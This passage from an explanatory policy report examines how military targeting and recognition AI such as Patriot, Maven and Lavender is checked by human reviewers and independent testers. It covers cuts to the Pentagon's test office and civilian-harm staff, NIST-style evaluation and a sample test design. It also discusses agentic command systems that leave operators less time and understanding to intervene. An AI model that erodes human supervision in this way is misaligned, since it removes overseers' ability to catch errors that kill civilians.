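Hawley had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and had warned the Army about its automatic mode in 1992. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, without testing whether they could. Hawley later concluded that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that a badly trained crew makes Patriot "a de facto fully automated system". The Army added training on such incidents and more supervision of firing decisions, but similar errors were still frequent in a later test of software meant to correct the problems.

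### When a check is a real check

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and some time to think, but almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to be checking. More time would have helped only because the aircraft was about to change course. In the Minab case, a planner could have studied the database entry for a week without finding the error.

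New information makes it much easier for people to catch a machine's errors. In the London face recognition trials, officers learned only from identity checks that most of the matches they had accepted by eye were wrong. For a targeting team, the equivalent might be a recent picture, a public map or a source who knows the building. Any of these is more useful than a second analyst looking at the same screen.

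Reviewers must also be able and willing to refuse. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not know that the order would cause a launch. More recently, the US Navy shot down one of its own jets after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that after word of the engagement came in, the officer on watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes.

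### Seconds per target

A US targeting officer can reportedly sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves at most 45 seconds for each target, down from 120. Israeli officers described taking 20 seconds per target with Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried approvals were probably wrong and that the error rate commanders accepted mattered more.

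Forty-five seconds could be enough if Maven removes only clerical work. Suppose an officer used to spend 90 seconds gathering documents and 30 seconds judging them. If the software cuts the gathering to ten seconds, the officer has 35 seconds left for judgement. But if the two minutes included a phone call to ask whether a building was still in use, the officer has probably stopped making it. The rate of approvals would be the same in both cases.

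More mistakes can get through when an officer reviews more proposals, even if the checks are as good as before. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the officer catches half of the wrong ones, he or she misses 0.75 an hour when reviewing 30 proposals and two when reviewing 80. To keep the number at 0.75, the officer would have to catch 81 per cent of the wrong proposals with less than half the time for each. Alternatively, three officers could share the 80 proposals and still have two minutes for each.

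At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its output (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Newer software may leave even less time for checking. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such agents leave operators with less time to intervene and a poorer understanding of what the system is doing. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not assess how to test supervision, which requires experiments with people.

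### People without the machine

People also make mistakes without AI. Untrained participants in the aircraft experiments did little better than chance in practice, and cadets got nearly a quarter of the pictures wrong. Military analysts scored 84 per cent in the comparison with Maven. In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy battery.

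People can also overrule a machine that is right. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

An army deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know how its people do with and without it, on the same cases and with the same time, rather than how the software compares with a perfect reviewer. An army deciding whether to keep the human check also needs to know how the software does alone, because it may do better without the check. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people compared faces with the help of software that was more than 90 per cent accurate. They did better with the software than without it,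 but worse than the software alone, because they overturned some of its correct answers and missed some of its errors.

That result covers only average accuracy on pairs of faces, so a human check may still be worth keeping if it stops the worst mistakes. But the check also takes time. Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, and probably all nine. Hawley considers these engagements too fast and complex for people to control directly. After the second shooting, the US Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this was too slow for ballistic missiles, but no more of them came.

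## How independent evaluation of targeting and recognition tools can work

An army needs a fair comparison to learn how well its people perform with and without a targeting system, but those with the best access to the evidence usually have a stake in the result. After a bad score, a company may lose a contract and the officers who run the programme may lose its budget. Units that use a system often assess their own results, as the F-117 wing did in 1991 when it relaxed its definition of a hit.

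Sellers and users also hold the flight logs and strike videos. Much of this material is secret, so outsiders can't tell what a quoted figure leaves out. Lin and colleagues describe the same conflict in driverless cars, where the operator has the fullest record of what went wrong and an interest in the conclusion. They still want operators involved. One analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars could compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers only because it had the company's mileage, which public crash databases lack. They ask for openness about definitions and data, and for outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

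An evaluator of a targeting system needs the operator's records, but should decide independently of the operator what counts as a target and a hit, which conditions to test, and when to publish.

### The Pentagon's test office

The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. The reasons included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). The director reports to the secretary of defense and Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons.

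The services' own test units carry out most operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for the programmes it oversees and writes its own assessment of the results. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until its operational test is complete. The maker's employees may not take part in that test unless they would also help to run the system in combat.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. It estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff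 and one senior leader.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The lawmakers' letter gives a fall from 126 to 30 and omits the partial recovery. The group that covers land warfare went from 19 posts to five. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, though GAO found several reasons for that. Remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes.

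The office oversees few of the Pentagon's faster programmes. In February 2026, nine months after the order, its oversight list included 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a route for buying prototypes quickly. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has separate entries for dozens of programmes, from trucks to hypersonic missiles, but its department-wide and Army sections have none for Maven.

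The same report supports rigorous statistics and describes the office as independent. It also proposes to use contractors' test data and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combined testing can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and GAO had urged the Pentagon in December 2025 to involve testers earlier. But the seller could end up choosing the test conditions. Contractor data would do little harm if government testers could see all of it, including the failures, and still ran their own trial at the end.

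By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the decision a month later. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever the report is restricted. Without the public reports, foreign buyers and journalists have much less to compare with advertised claims.

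### Hidden photographs and planted volunteers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. Companies send NIST their software in compiled form. NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the companies have never seen, mostly from visa applications, border crossings and police arrests. Every company follows the same protocol, and NIST publishes each company's results under its name.

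The maker of a face recognition program can loosen its cut-off score to find more true matches, but this also produces more false ones. NIST therefore sets each program's cut-off to give the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and compares how many true matches each program misses. In 2019 it tested 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. For many programs, the false match rate differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, which an overall average would have hidden.

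A military version of NIST's face recognition tests could work the same way, using drone video instead of faces, but it would have the same limits. NIST's main tests use still photographs, with no operator and no opponent. Companies that resubmit their software many times can also learn from the scores which changes help, so the hidden photographs gradually become less useful for testing. NIST restricts how often a company may submit, and a military tester could also replace some of its test videos each year.

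Britain's National Physical Laboratory tests complete facial recognition systems on the street. It puts volunteers' faces on the watchlist, so it can count how often the system misses them, which the police cannot do in ordinary use. Its 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's software found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a strict match threshold, but significantly more false alerts for Black people at looser ones. Police forces commissioned that test, which shows that users can pay for an evaluation that someone else runs.

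### The people who check what strikes hit

Laboratories can test software before an army uses it, but someone also has to find out what the strikes hit. In the US military, this was the job of civilian-harm staff. Their main centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by that autumn, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Across the Pentagon and its commands, the number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, according to an NPR report carried by WNMU-FM (2026).

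The Pentagon has cut its civilian protection staff, and officials say the remaining nine may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike (Turse 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). The cuts went against military advice (Rose and Allam 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). In August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the staff, to about 70 specialists.

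The programme had problems before the cuts. The Pentagon's inspector general judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four (DoD OIG, 2026). Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign tasks to offices. After the cuts began, progress reversed, and the department did not fully meet any objective by the September 2025 deadline. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

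The most serious loss for measuring accuracy was a shared database of civilian-harm reports, due to open on 1 October 2025, which the Army stopped funding. It would have put reports from every command into one format, which analysts need to compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI. They would also need a record of which strikes used AI, and the military may not have one.

Commanders have their own reasons to want this information. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their normal work. But civilian-harm assessors belong to the organisation they assess, so even a fully staffed office would need outsiders to check a sample of its decisions.

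The centre also worked on Maven. It built a map layer that shows where civilians are, and an AI assistant that cut the time staff took to validate this information by 97 per cent in a 2025 exercise. The centre gives no error rate for the information.

### Which rules bind

The rules for testing military AI range from laws to advice.

| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US law on the test office (10 U.S.C. § 139) | DOT&E's role and its annual report | Binding until Congress changes it |
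| Pentagon instructions 5000.87 and 5000.89 | Buying software; testing and evaluation | Binding on programmes, but the Pentagon can rewrite them |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Weapons with autonomous functions | The same; the president ordered a rewrite in June 2026 |
| Testing guidance from the Pentagon's AI office (2024) | AI systems of all kinds | Advisory |
| British directive JSP 936 (2024) | AI in the Ministry of Defence | Binding within the ministry |
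| NATO principles of responsible AI use (2021) | Members' military AI | Political commitment |

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found clear direction on cybersecurity and on delivering software in stages, but weak or no direction on training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary guidance, such as the AI office's, filled some of the gaps. This was a paper exercise, so real programme offices may do better or worse. But the gaps they found correspond to failures that have already happened, such as Maven's fall in accuracy on new terrain.

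The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy and retesting after a system changes. Those are good requirements for a drone with terminal guidance. They probably do not cover a system that only recommends targets for a person to approve, because such a system isn't a weapon.

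On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing. The effects of a change are hard to judge because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes separate rules that a Senate panel has approved, but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

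None of these rules binds a company directly. A seller must give testers access to its software, logs and failed trials only if the contract requires it. The buyer has the most power to insist on this access before signing.

Tests can follow every rule and still not show how a system will behave in use. Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims about it, the evidence, and the argument that the evidence supports the claims. They think the argument is the weak point for AI agents, which choose their own sources and remember earlier sessions. After a month of use, an agent is no longer quite the system that testers approved, even if nobody has updated it. They conclude that testers can support narrow claims, such as good performance within a defined mission, and should give their evidence an expiry date.

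### A model test for a vehicle recogniser

Suppose a company advertises an alert precision of 90 per cent for software that labels tanks and army trucks in drone video. An independent laboratory could check the claim as follows.

Before anyone runs the software, the laboratory records what counts as a target, the cut-off score for an alert, the number of alerts to check and the pass mark. Otherwise the company could quote the detection rate from a loose cut-off alongside the precision from a strict one. Defining a target in advance also prevents a dispute like the one over who counted as a militant on Lavender's list.

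Testers keep the test video hidden from the developer and film it in places that supplied no training data, so that the software cannot rely on familiar terrain. They park real vehicles there and film them from several angles, in rain, fog and snow as well as sunshine, with some under nets and trees. They add inflatable tanks, burnt-out wrecks and local civilian lorries.

**Check enough alerts.** If the true precision is p and testers check n independent alerts, the 95 per cent margin of error e is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives:

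n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a precision of 90 per cent and a margin of three percentage points, evaluators need a sample of 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 alerts. A margin of six points requires 96 alerts, and a margin of one point requires about 3,460.

The alerts must be independent of one another. If the laboratory has ten pictures of each of 38 vehicles, and the software tends to get all ten pictures of a vehicle right or all ten wrong, the sample size is effectively 38 and the margin of error is nearly ten points.

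Testing every combination of conditions to this standard would be expensive. Five conditions that are each present or absent (a new place, bad weather, a steep view, camouflage and decoys) make 32 combinations, which would take 12,288 alerts. Testers can instead check 24 alerts in each combination, or 768 in total. Each condition is then present for 384 alerts and absent for 384, so testers can measure its average effect well. DOT&E recommends this approach, called design of experiments. However, 24 alerts give a margin of error of about 12 points for any single combination, so the laboratory should check more alerts in the combinations that matter most.

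The laboratory should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, because precision on the test video depends on how many targets the testers put in it. It can then calculate precision for several plausible base rates. Estimating the detection rate to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 known targets in each condition. Estimating the false alarm rate takes far more examples, but these are easy to find, because testers can run the software on video from a region with no tanks or army trucks, where every alert is wrong. If it flags none of 30,000 vehicles there, its false alarm rate in those conditions is probably below one in 10,000, which is low enough for a search in which targets are rare.

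An independent laboratory can give trained analysts the same video and time limit, and randomly assign them to work with or without the software. It also scores the software alone. Random assignment keeps the laboratory from crediting the software with gains that come from practice. An army can then see whether the software helps its analysts and whether they catch its errors.

The mistakes at Belgrade and Minab came from wrong database entries, which recognition tests would not have caught. In an exercise, testers can put outdated or misplaced entries into the target list and count how many the staff find. The staff must not know which entries are false or how many there are. If they catch all of 59 planted errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the staff miss fewer than about one in 20 errors of that kind.

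The laboratory should retest the software after each update, because overall accuracy can rise even when the update introduces new errors. Suppose the software labels 346 of 384 vehicles correctly before an update and 353 after. The update may have corrected 27 errors and introduced 20 new ones, and all 20 could involve civilian lorries. The laboratory should therefore compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle. It should also repeat the test when the army changes its sensor, moves to a new region or encounters new camouflage.

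For every strike, the army would log the software version, its score, the age of the database entry, how long the reviewer took and anything the reviewer changed. It would also log rejected proposals, because reviewers can be wrong about those too. Investigators would then visit a random sample of strike sites. If four of 384 sampled strikes hit the wrong thing, the estimated error rate is about 1 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.3 to nearly 3 per cent. Random sampling can easily miss rare disasters. A sample of 384 from the 13,500 American strikes in Iran would have had a 3 per cent chance of including the Minab school, so investigators would also have to follow up every credible complaint.

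| Part of the test | Failure it would catch | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed beforehand | Loose or shifting definitions | F-117 hits, Lavender |
| Video from new places and angles | Learning the background | Radar networks, Maven in the Philippines |
| Bad weather and camouflage | Scores from easy conditions only | Guided bombs in the Gulf War |
| Decoys and wrecks | Strikes on worthless objects | Kosovo |
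| 384 independent alerts | Lucky or unlucky results | German drone trials |
| Human comparison | Unproven benefit to the people using it | Maven's early tests |
| Planted database errors | Unchecked data behind a target | Belgrade, Minab |
| Retest after updates | Out-of-date scores | Maven in Ukraine |
| Visits to a random sample of strikes | Overcounted hits, unrecorded civilian deaths | Laos, northern Iraq |

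### Objections

Independent evaluators do not need the military to publish sensor footage or target lists, which officials can fairly say they can't release. After the Gulf War, GAO's auditors worked from classified files and published a summary. NIST's method depends on keeping the test photographs secret. Evaluators with security clearance could see everything and publish the method, the number of cases and whether the system passed. The Pentagon's test office published unclassified reports on secret weapons for decades, so secrecy alone does not explain the reports' removal in 2026.

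Delay is a more serious objection. A drone that works a third of the time may be worth having in a war, and soldiers can die while testers wait for snow to test in. But an army can approve a system in stages. It could allow the vehicle recogniser on open ground with the sensor the laboratory has tested, and extend permission to woodland once it has results from there. Richard and colleagues similarly treat approval as a decision to revisit while the system is in use. Testers can also collect video while the company is still developing the software, and once they have it, checking 768 alerts is a small job.

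An enemy could learn from published results. If the laboratory announced that the software did badly among trees, enemy tank crews would hide there. Many would do so anyway once they saw which tanks survived, but there is still a good case for giving the full breakdown only to commanders and legislators with clearance, and publishing it some years later. But in the meantime, a seller could keep advertising its best score. A contract could forbid the seller to quote a score without naming the test conditions, and let the laboratory say publicly when an advertisement contradicts its results.

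The hardest problem is establishing the correct answers to score a tool against. Testers can park a tank in a field to see whether a tool recognizes it, but they have no equivalent test for a system like Lavender, which judges whether a person belongs to an armed group. People whose membership is certain, such as captured fighters, may differ from those the software will be used to assess. When investigators cannot visit a bombed house, satellite pictures, phone interviews and local records can settle some cases. Evaluators should report the unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as successes.

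Richard and colleagues suggest that when no test can remove an uncertainty, a named person should be responsible for the risk and approval should expire after a set time. This makes someone answerable for using the system but does not produce an error rate, and an army that cannot check who its targets were should not quote one.
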